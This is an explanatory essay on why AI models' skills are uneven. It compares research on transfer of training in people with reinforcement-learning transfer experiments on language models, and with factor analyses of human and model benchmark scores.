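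The best test would follow the same models on tasks that a program can score and tasks that need human judgement to score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came close to this in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on program-scored coding and optimisation tasks. The models were also getting better at tasks that need human judgement to score.

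In one of these tasks, models designed a new test of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in about a year. It also reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, which seems inconsistent with the second rating unless the bar was low. Models did worse than people at another task, scoring philosophical arguments.

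Models are at or above expert level where a program can check the answer, and around or below it where people have to judge, which fits the hypothesis. Models also improve at tasks they cannot practise, so a strict version of the hypothesis, in which they improve only at what they can practise, is wrong. Whether they improve more slowly at those tasks is still unclear, because nobody knows how to compare a rise from below a threshold to just above it with the steady doubling in the length of software tasks that models can complete. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

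Reinforcement learning itself could have produced the gains in judgement in at least two ways. Skills learned on checkable problems may spread to other tasks, and laboratories may have found ways to check more kinds of work. In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on medical and scientific questions that had no single right answer, by having a second model grade each response against a checklist written for that question. This worked better than having the second model give an overall rating. Whether a task can be checked therefore depends partly on how much effort someone puts into building a check, and the range of tasks that models can practise keeps growing.

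OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well coding agents, models that carry out multi-step software work, do the company's own research tasks. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). If checkability were all that mattered, we might expect the reverse, because inference code either works or doesn't and its speed is easy to measure, while monitoring a training run seems to call for some judgement. But the coding tasks may have been much harder. Most of this evidence doesn't separate difficulty from checkability. For example, OpenAI found that its models do worse on work assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks, which are both easier and more checkable.

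Chess is an even clearer exception. It meets all three of Karpathy's conditions about as well as any task could, since a program can reset the board, play millions of games and see who won. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, a system built for board games, played far better than any human after 44 million games against itself. Yet in Kolasani and colleagues' tests, o3, a reasoning model that was excellent at mathematics, played only slightly better than an average player.

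Karpathy's 2026 version of the hypothesis allows for this. In an interview summarised by MarketNews, he added a second factor, the attention that laboratories give to a task in training. Models can be weak at a perfectly checkable task if no laboratory has focused on it. This might also explain why models that are superb at programming give bad advice on whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, an example from Karpathy that Dubach cites in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*.

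The second factor makes the hypothesis more plausible but much harder to test. Companies rarely publish what their models have practised, so almost any weakness can be explained afterwards as a lack of practice. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model themselves. Dongyoon Hwang and colleagues did this with chess in 2025, training several small language models by reinforcement learning, with a strong chess network scoring their moves. The models improved, but they all plateaued far below expert level, apparently because they had learned too little about chess in pretraining for practice to build on.

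## Training one skill and testing others

Reinforcement learning improves a model at the kind of problem it practises, but the model's skill profile also depends on how that practice affects its other skills. Psychologists have studied this effect in people for over a century. Many nineteenth-century schools taught Latin and geometry partly because educators believed these subjects strengthened the mind generally, and early experiments on transfer tested that belief.

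### Practice and identical elements

*The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) reports experiments in which people practised small tasks and were tested on similar ones before and after. In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both an *e* and an *s*. In another, they guessed the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. After one or two thousand guesses, they had become more accurate with rectangles like the ones they had practised on, but had improved less with other shapes.

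The researchers concluded that practice carries over to another task only where the two share "identical elements". For example, someone who has learned what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can compare a triangle with it, and someone who has noticed that his guesses are usually too low can add a little to any guess. Both are particular pieces of knowledge that happen to be useful in more than one task, and on this view people have no general power of observation for practice to strengthen.

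Accuracy was uneven even within the practised task. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres and 3.1 for areas of 42. With only ten guesses at each size, any one gap like this could be luck, but four of the six sets of guesses had too many large gaps for luck to be a plausible explanation. People's skills can apparently be jagged on a very fine scale too, though this would go unnoticed outside a laboratory.

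### Knowing a solution and thinking to use it

Two tasks can share an element without the learner noticing. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour at once from different directions.

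Before trying to solve the doctor's problem, some students read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down several roads at once. The researchers told them that the story might help, and 76% of them found the solution, compared with 8% of students who had no story. When the story was instead about a general who splits up his army so that a parade can reach the whole country, only 49% found it. The soldiers do much the same thing in both stories, but only the fortress story poses a problem like the doctor's.

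In a later experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant stories, supposedly as a memory test, and then tried the tumour puzzle. Of those who got the hint, 92% solved it, compared with 20% of those who didn't. The groups were small, but Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the comparison and also found a significant advantage for students with the hint. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) cite several other studies in which people rarely made such connections without prompting when the problems came from different fields and looked different.

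Students already had all the information they needed to work out how to treat the tumour, and the hint only prompted them to use it. A person's score can therefore rise sharply without any new learning, which is important for interpreting the experiments on models.

### Chess, music and memory training

Sala and Gobet based their doubts about chess lessons on experiments in which children learned chess or music, or trained their working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). They expressed each effect as the trained children's lead over a comparison group, in standard deviations.

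The results depend heavily on what the comparison group did:

| Training | Comparison group did nothing extra | Comparison group did another activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Psychologists call the second kind of group an active control. Children who start something new may be excited by it, or may expect to do better on the tests and try harder, and children in an active control group have the same advantages. For chess, the overall effect was 0.34, but in the only experiment with an active control group it was 0.10.

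Near transfer remained in the stricter comparison with active controls. Children who trained their working memory scored 0.44 standard deviations higher than those controls on other memory tests.

In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) combined 14 meta-analyses with about 22,000 participants, which also covered video games and physically active games. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12. When they kept only studies with active controls and corrected for results that probably went unpublished, it fell to 0.00. They conclude that "far-transfer effects do not exist", which is slightly too strong because only three chess samples had active controls, and the earlier figures for music do not rule out an effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

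Gobet and Sala found that the training programmes' results differed by no more than we would expect from chance. They were testing a plausible claim by 48 researchers in the field, who argued more optimistically in 2019 that each kind of training is different and should be judged separately.

Schooling is better evidence for transfer. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that an extra year of education raises intelligence test scores by one to five points, on a scale where 15 points is a standard deviation. Abler children tend to stay in school longer, but some of the data came from changes in the law that kept nearly everyone in school longer. Those data still showed a gain of about two points per year.

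But a year of school trains many skills. Children practise reading, arithmetic, following written instructions and sitting tests, and an intelligence test draws on all of these. The gains are therefore compatible with the theory of identical elements, because schooling and the test share many elements. They suggest that people can improve broadly if they train broadly, and a model's pretraining is a more extreme case of broad training.

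### A model trained only on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran the corresponding experiment on a model. They further trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba, on math problems alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, and another by imitating a larger model's written solutions to the same problems (supervised fine-tuning). The scores below are percentages.

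| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| MATH500 (easier mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
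| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised every other score, though several only slightly. Training by imitation improved mathematics by a similar amount but caused large losses elsewhere. The researchers also compared more than 20 existing models and found the same general pattern. Models trained by imitation transferred less of their improvement to other tasks and often got worse on tests that need little reasoning.

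To summarise transfer in one number, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. It starts from the relative gain on each test:

relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

They average the relative gains within a group of tests and divide by the average for mathematics:

Transferability Index = (average gain on the other tests / average gain on mathematics tests) × 100%

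An index of 100% means the other scores rose by the same proportion as the mathematics scores. An index of zero means they did not change on average, and a negative index means they fell.

For the model trained by reinforcement learning, the paper reports an index of 79.6% on the four "other reasoning" tests, which cover science, programming, planning and medicine. Recalculating the index from the published scores gives about 84%. Either figure suggests that most of the improvement carried over, but both depend almost entirely on ACPBench, the planning test. The model's ACPBench score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511%, while its other three scores rose by between 7% and 37%. Without ACPBench, the index is about 15%.

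The same calculation gives the imitation model an index of about 86% with ACPBench and roughly zero without it. Imitation therefore scores slightly higher than reinforcement learning on the full index, even though the imitation model got worse at programming and medicine. Relative gains shouldn't be averaged when one test starts from a very low score.

The starting score of 10.7% is suspiciously low, because ACPBench consists of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, on which guessing should score far higher. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3% for the same untrained model. The model in the earlier study was probably failing to give its answers in a form that the scoring program could read. If so, much of the apparent transfer to planning was the model learning to finish its answers properly.

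Some of the losses probably have a similar explanation. HaluEval questions require a yes or a no, so random guessing would score about 50%, and poor judgement alone can't explain the imitation model's 2.3%. Researchers call such losses catastrophic forgetting, but a model may still have the knowledge and no longer answer in the required way, which makes little difference to a user who needs an answer.

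Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does less damage because the model learns from its own attempts, whereas imitation trains it to match another model's writing on every word. Consistent with this, they found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity less than imitation did. In mathematical answers, reinforcement learning mainly affected connecting words such as "but" and "so", while imitation also affected many words unrelated to the task.

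### The same training in two model families

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and a Google model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, by reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, which came from the earlier study. Both improved overall at mathematics, Gemma much less than Qwen. On 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, the two models moved in opposite directions. Some examples:

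| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling other software) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

Earlier training may also explain part of the difference between the models. Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen had not, so Qwen had more to gain from learning how to answer questions at all. Qwen's own results also vary between studies. Its scores for following instructions and spotting false statements rose slightly in the 2025 study by Huan and colleagues but fell by about 7 points each in the 2026 study, even though both used the same starting model and similar training.

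Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain both the gains and the losses by supposing that training changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. They treat an answer as two steps, in which the model first picks a strategy and then carries it out:

chance of success = sum, over the strategies that work, of (chance of picking the strategy × chance of carrying it out correctly)

Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that worked on the training problems more likely. This preference spreads to other problems that the model represents in a similar way, whether or not the same strategies work there. In one limiting case, training eliminates the strategies it doesn't favour and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

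Suppose a model facing a new problem picks strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and mathematics training favours A and B. After training, it picks A 62.5% of the time, B 37.5% and C never. If only B works on the new problem, the model's chance of choosing correctly rises from 30% to 37.5%. If only C works, the chance falls from 20% to zero. The model has learned no new strategy in either case, but a tester would report transfer in the first and forgetting in the second.

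The same explanation applies to imitation, except that the strategies that survive are the ones the teacher happened to demonstrate. The teacher in this study was a larger Qwen model. After training to imitate it, the smaller Qwen model got worse on 10 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, and Gemma, whose original strategies were presumably less like the teacher's, got worse on all 14.

The researchers looked for these shifts directly by collecting 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, both before and after reinforcement learning, and having another model sort the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, Qwen used three different methods before reinforcement learning and only one of them in all 16 answers afterward.

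About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that the strategies were new, because 16 answers are a small sample. A strategy that the untrained model used 2% of the time would be missing from 16 answers about 72% of the time.

Giving a model many attempts at each problem is another way to see what it could do before training. On AIME 2024, training doubled Qwen's success rate on a single attempt, from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 25. Luck could easily explain the two-problem difference, but it seems clear that the untrained model could already reach nearly all the solutions, if only very occasionally. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, by contrast, training raised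 the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. This could also be reweighting, if training made extremely rare strategies more common, or the model could have learned something new.

Forgetting can have a trivial cause. One ToolUse question required a single request for facts about axolotls. The untrained Qwen model made the request and stopped. The trained model made the same request but then invented further steps and repeated it, so it failed the question. Working at length helps in mathematics, but here it turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

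### Skills that need their own training

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, it should transfer best to subjects that were common in pretraining. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models on 3,000 problems from one of six subjects at a time, then tested them on all six. The subjects were mathematics, programming, science, logic, reading tables, and "simulation", which means working out what a piece of code does without running it. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved readily after training on other subjects, but scores in logic, tables and simulation improved little unless the model trained on those subjects directly.

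The researchers think the difference comes from pretraining, since internet text contains far more mathematics and code than logic puzzles. They didn't measure how much of each the pretraining data contained, so this is only a guess, but a sensible one. Harder tests also benefited less from training on other subjects, even within mathematics.

They also trained a model on all six kinds together, using more data. It scored 39% on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. Three models that other teams had trained from the same starting point, mostly on mathematics and science, scored 1% or less.

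*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry in a smaller Qwen model. Its logic test used puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth.

| Trained on | Gain on MATH500 (points) | Final score on the logic test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 30.3% |
| Science | 20.8 | 25.9% |
| Logic | 24.2 | 97.7% |
| Mixed puzzles | 18.2 | 32.9% |

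Training the model on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers improved its mathematics almost as much as training it on mathematics did. The model probably already knew the mathematics, since the puzzles are unlikely to have contained that much of it. Any training that rewarded correct answers probably got it to work through problems and state an answer. The logic puzzles, however, required something it hadn't learned.

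Mathematics training raised the model's score on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, from about 10% to about 20%. Yang and colleagues count this as moderate transfer, but both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the gain doesn't show that the model's knowledge of science improved.

One apparent exception to the finding about logic probably has little to do with logic. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that mathematics training raised a Qwen model's average score on logic puzzles from 9.1% to 24.1%. Most of the increase came from Zebra puzzles, where the model scored 0.3% before training, 21% after mathematics training and 31% after programming training. A version of the same model that could already follow instructions scored 31.5% without either.

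Li and colleagues also found that mathematics training lowered the average programming score across two tests of writing short programs from 67.5% to 60.6%. The score on one test rose from 70% to 82%, while the score on the other fell from 65% to 39%. Even a skill as narrow as writing short programs can therefore seem to improve or decline depending on the test.

### Do models transfer more than people?

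Researchers have rarely given people and models the same transfer test. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, set in a virtual room with seven levers and a door. Pushing the right two levers in the right order unlocks the door, and the player has 30 attempts to find all three combinations that work. In some rooms, one lever releases three others, while in other rooms, any of three levers releases the same fourth one. A new room has the levers in different places but keeps the same pattern.

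People needed an average of 20.7 attempts in a first room and 13.9 after experiencing the pattern, or 33% fewer. Of the four models tested, all from late 2025, GPT-5.2 did worst, needing 10.5% more attempts, and Gemini 3 Flash did best, needing 19.3% fewer. Only Gemini's improvement was statistically significant. People also found their first solution in the new room faster. No model was significantly faster at this, though Gemini found its second solution much faster once it had the first.

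Xiang and colleagues conclude that people carry an abstract pattern into a new situation, while models first have to get oriented in it. But the comparison isn't quite equal, because people in the 2018 experiment that supplied the human data worked the levers themselves, whereas the models only read a description of another room's solutions. Some of the human improvement may come from familiarity with the game, especially since knowing the pattern doesn't reveal which levers matter in a new room. Gemini also had less scope to improve, as it needed 9.1 attempts without help, fewer than people needed with experience.

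In training experiments, however, models transfer more than people by one measure. A few months of music lessons or memory exercises have almost no effect on a child's other abilities, while reinforcement learning on mathematics can raise a model's scores in science or programming by several points. But most of these gains look like the effect of Gick and Holyoak's hint, which raised the success rate from 20% to 92% without teaching anyone anything new. In subjects that pretraining seems to have covered thinly, such as logic puzzles, models transfer poorly, much as people do. The evidence therefore doesn't show that models transfer newly learned skills better than people do.

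The learners in the two kinds of experiment also start with very different experience. A child who takes up chess is already used to answering questions and taking tests. A pretrained model has been trained on text about nearly every school subject but has had little practice at answering in the form a test requires, so almost any further training can raise many of its scores at once. The training in the October 2026 study involved about 1.6 million attempts at problems, far more practice than any course for children could provide.

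Most model experiments also lack an active control group. They compare a model's scores before and after training, a design that produced apparent benefits in research on people that later vanished. Yang and colleagues' results allow a rough correction. If logic training serves as the control, 1.5 points of the 25.7-point gain in mathematics came specifically from practising mathematics. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues ran something close to a placebo test by rewarding a Qwen mathematics model at random. Its MATH500 score rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards helped models from other families much less, so these figures shouldn't be taken as typical.

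Forgetting is the clearest difference between people and models. In Sala and Gobet's averages, the largest fall in any school subject was 0.07 standard deviations, in literacy after music lessons, which is well within the range of chance. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38% to 25%, about the level of guessing. Children keep reading and talking while they learn the violin, but a model is updated only on its training data, and each update can alter parameters that its other skills depend on.

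Training on several subjects together avoids much of this loss. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 40% in science and 95% in logic. Laboratories can therefore protect a skill by keeping it in the training mixture, but they first have to know it is at risk. Human teachers don't normally need to check for this kind of loss, because learning the violin, for example, doesn't make a pupil forget how to read.

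## Test scores that rise together in people and in models

Practising one skill does little for a person's unrelated skills, yet people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this tendency in 1904, after comparing schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics with each other and with how well the children could tell musical notes apart. All the correlations were positive, and Spearman proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, contributes to performance on every test.

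Psychologists have since found the same positive manifold in many countries and, with simpler tasks, in dogs and mice. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between two human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Correlations of this size still allow many people to score unevenly across tests. If scores follow a bell curve and two tests correlate at 0.5, people two standard deviations above average on one test will typically be one above average on the other, but about one in eight will be below average on it.

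### The first component and Carroll's hierarchy

The usual way to summarise a positive manifold is to calculate its first principal component. This is the weighted average of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between test-takers. When every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the total variance is:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

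where k is the number of tests. Ten tests with correlations of 0.45 give a share of about 51%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives the usual human range as 40% to 60%. The share also depends on how many tests there are. With the same correlations but only four tests, it would be 59%, and four completely unrelated tests would still give 25%.

General ability therefore leaves about half the variation between people unexplained, and much of that remainder has its own structure. In 1993 the American psychologist John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 400 datasets and arranged human abilities in three levels, with general ability at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as solving unfamiliar problems, using acquired knowledge, processing images and holding information in short-term memory. At the bottom are many narrow abilities, such as reading comprehension.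 Two vocabulary tests correlate more strongly with each other than a vocabulary test does with a mental rotation test, because they share a broad ability as well as the general one.

The general factor doesn't depend much on which tests a psychologist chooses. Krakauer cites work in which g scores from independently designed sets of tests correlated above 0.95 with each other.

### Four explanations of the human pattern

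A summary of correlations doesn't show what caused them. Krakauer separates "psychometric g", the statistical summary, from "psychological g", a single real capacity that causes people to do well or badly on every test. Spearman believed in psychological g and thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Arthur Jensen, who later defended the idea, suggested it might be the speed or efficiency of the brain.

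Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, showed in 1916 that the same correlations can arise with no common cause at all. Suppose the mind has a very large number of small, independent elements, which Thomson came to call bonds, and each test uses a random sample of them. Any two tests will have some bonds in common by chance, and anyone who is strong in those will do better on both tests. If all bonds matter equally, the expected correlation between tests A and B is:

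r = √(share of all bonds used by A × share used by B)

Two tests that each use half the bonds will have a correlation of 0.5, about the average between tests in people, even though no bond is more general than any other.

In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities start out independent and help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary understands more explanations and so learns to reason better, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. A simplified version with two abilities looks like this:

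vocabulary = own limit + m × reasoning

reasoning = own limit + m × vocabulary

Here m is how much each ability adds to the other. If the two limits are unrelated and vary equally between children, the correlation between the adult abilities is 2m / (1 + m²). Even an m of 0.25 gives a correlation of 0.47.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's 2016 explanation also relies on overlap, but the overlap isn't random. They argue that nearly all tests use a few general processes, such as controlling attention and keeping information in mind, along with processes specific to one kind of test. The general processes can act as a bottleneck, so someone who loses track of a question halfway through will get it wrong however good their vocabulary is.

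A bottleneck should matter less to people whose general processes are strong, so correlations between tests should be weaker among high scorers. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel found in 1989 that correlations were about twice as high in the least able group as in the most able. A 2017 meta-analysis by Diana Blum and Heinz Holling also supported this pattern. But Aja Murray and colleagues had shown in 2013 that badly designed tests can produce it too. If a test has too few hard questions, able people's scores bunch near the top, which lowers the correlations whatever the real structure of their abilities. Psychologists still disagree about how much of the pattern is real.

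The experiments on far transfer help a little in choosing between the explanations. If m were 0.25 for memory and reasoning, the memory training that raised children's scores on other memory tests by 0.44 standard deviations should have raised their reasoning scores by about 0.11. Gobet and Sala estimated far transfer at zero. This counts against van der Maas's theory but does not refute it, because abilities might strengthen each other over years of childhood but not over a few weeks of training. The other three theories are consistent with the result if practice improves only what is specific to the practised task.

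### How many factors do models have?

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) did this with 29 models and 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. The correlations were mostly positive, averaging 0.56, but the researchers concluded that three factors described the scores better than one. They interpreted these factors, which together explained 82% of the variance, as comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next word in a text).

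Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better and predict text worse, another sign that training can improve one ability while weakening another. These results are tentative because 29 models are very few for an analysis of 27 tasks, many were different sizes of the same model, and the three-factor description fitted the data rather poorly.

Ilić and Gignac used far more models, starting with 3,862 from a public collection and removing near-duplicates until 591 remained. All the correlations between their 12 tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a single general factor explained about 66% of the variance. By this measure, ability is more general in models than in people.

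The tests probably explain some of the difference between models and people. Several had hundreds or thousands of questions, which would exhaust a person long before the end but left little room for luck in the models' scores. On the six shortest tests, the models' average correlation fell to 0.63. None of the tests involved spatial ability, and human scores also correlate more strongly when all the tests are verbal. On a standard intelligence test, the average correlation between verbal scores is 0.55 to 0.60, which is still lower than the models' average.

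Test scores may also rise together because some models can't handle multiple-choice questions. On the US history test, which had four options per question, half the models scored 79% or more, but the average was only 65%. This suggests that one group of models did well and another scored close to what guessing would produce. If the weaker group couldn't handle the format, they would have done badly on every multiple-choice test, however much history, law or medicine they had learned.

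*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. The factors included understanding long documents, following instructions and graduate-level reasoning.

Much of the disagreement over whether there are one, three or eight factors is about method. Maimon and colleagues assumed that their eight factors were uncorrelated, which rules out a general factor above them, and chose how many to keep partly by aiming to explain 85% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues allowed their three factors to correlate and found correlations from 0.22 to 0.51, so these factors could be the middle level of a hierarchy like Carroll's, with a general factor on top. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor but also needed a smaller one beneath it for knowledge and reading.

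The research organisation Epoch AI has compared a wider range of benchmarks, which it sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. It ranked the models on each benchmark and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

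Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to a larger but less complete dataset. The first component captured about half the variance, which is within the human range. Few models had scores on every benchmark, so the analysis filled in missing scores using those of similar models. This may have made the benchmarks look more closely related than they are.

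### Why models' scores go together so closely

If a psychologist gave the same tests to a group ranging from four-year-olds to adults, the scores would be very highly correlated, because older people would do better on everything. Studies of g avoid this by comparing people of about the same age, but studies of AI often mix models from different years. For example, METR's measure of task length covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Epoch AI warns that almost any benchmark will rank models this far apart in a similar order.

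Krakauer measured this effect in 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. The first component explained 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model was above or below the line, which is like comparing each child with the average for its age. The first component's share fell to 77%, still well above the human range. Release date therefore accounts for some of the general factor in models but not most of it.

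Models released at the same time also differ in size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general ability and its number of parameters. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in analyses like these appears to be largely a proxy for size. Developers can make one model a hundred times larger than another, and no comparable difference between people complicates the human studies to the same degree.

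Similar training data also makes test scores rise together. Most companies train their models on much the same internet text, which covers law, medicine, history and programming. A model trained on more of this text, or on a better selection of it, will know more about all these subjects, so its scores in law and medicine will both be higher even if knowing the law doesn't help in medicine.

Companies also choose what to improve. They compete on the same published benchmarks, and when Google released Gemini 3 it listed results on 19 of them. A company with more money and researchers can work on all 19, so its models will tend to score higher on all of them. We would see a positive manifold even if each improvement took a separate team and didn't help with anything else.

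### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor in models has risen and fallen. He grouped models into four periods and analysed their scores on the same four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, contest mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
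| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

His explanation is that companies first all made their models larger and trained them on more data, then began to specialise. Reasoning models, for instance, use their extra computation on problems where longer working helps.

The fall to 64% is very weak evidence for this because it comes from only four models. With so few models, even random scores on four tests would produce a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to establish a second factor. The earlier fall, from 92% with eight models to 80% with seven, could also be due to chance.

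Even if the fall in correlations is real, the cause may be scores nearing the maximum rather than specialisation. By late 2024 the best models were close to full marks on several of these benchmarks, and bunching near the top weakens the correlations between scores. Murray and colleagues raised the same objection to the finding about high-scoring people. Harder benchmarks would separate the models again and might bring the correlations back up.

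Krakauer also looks for trade-offs by subtracting the general factor and correlating what is left. On the five-benchmark set, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. When five tests have nearly equal weights in the general factor, as these did, what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, so positive values have to be offset by negative ones. The average correlation will then be close to −1/4 whether or not the models make trade-offs. The positive correlations that remained are more informative. Contest mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53, which suggests that there are narrower groups of abilities below the general one.

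### Deep and contingent generality

Epoch AI's analysis describes two worlds that could produce the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise or lower that ability, so raising it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers work on all of the abilities required.

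The deep world is Spearman's theory applied to models. The contingent world doesn't quite match any of the four theories about people. Its closest human equivalent might be a rich school that hires good teachers for every subject. Its pupils would do better than other children in both French and chemistry because they were taught both well, not because French helps with chemistry.

Epoch AI's evidence for the contingent world comes from the second component in its data, which is only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively bad at understanding images and at advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

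This analysis, which dates from 2025, is suggestive but limited. If later versions of Claude are better at mathematics, Anthropic may have started to invest heavily in it, as the contingent reading implies, or a rise in some general ability may have improved mathematics along with everything else. We can't tell which from benchmark scores alone.

Epoch AI thinks companies' spending provides stronger evidence. Companies pay for specialised training exercises in particular industries, which would be a waste if improving one ability improved them all. Even this isn't conclusive, since a company might buy accounting exercises and find that they also help with law.

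Training experiments are a more direct test, because researchers change one thing and see what else changes. The results are mixed. Mathematics training improved performance in other subjects, which fits the deep world, at least on the surface, but transfer to logic puzzles was poor, which fits the contingent world. Most plausibly, pretraining improves many abilities together, while later training has more specific effects. But pretraining covers so many subjects that its broad effects don't establish that a single ability lies behind them.

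Epoch AI also suggests testing whether a benchmark that measures something unusual correlates with general capability. In the deep world, it should. But outsiders don't know which tasks models have been trained on, so they can't tell which ones are unusual for a model. Researchers also tend to notice a new benchmark when the best models do badly on it, and a collection of such benchmarks would make general capability look less general than it is.

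If ability is contingent, developers must pay for each improvement separately, and a skill that nobody works on may stay poor for years. Models could still keep improving at almost everything, but only while companies can afford to keep working on all of it.

### Can a model have one general factor and still be jagged?

The ADeLe Team, which developed a different way of measuring models, argues that it is inconsistent to say that models are jagged and also that they have only one to three underlying abilities. The team reasons that if one number captures nearly everything about a model, its profile can't have many peaks and valleys.

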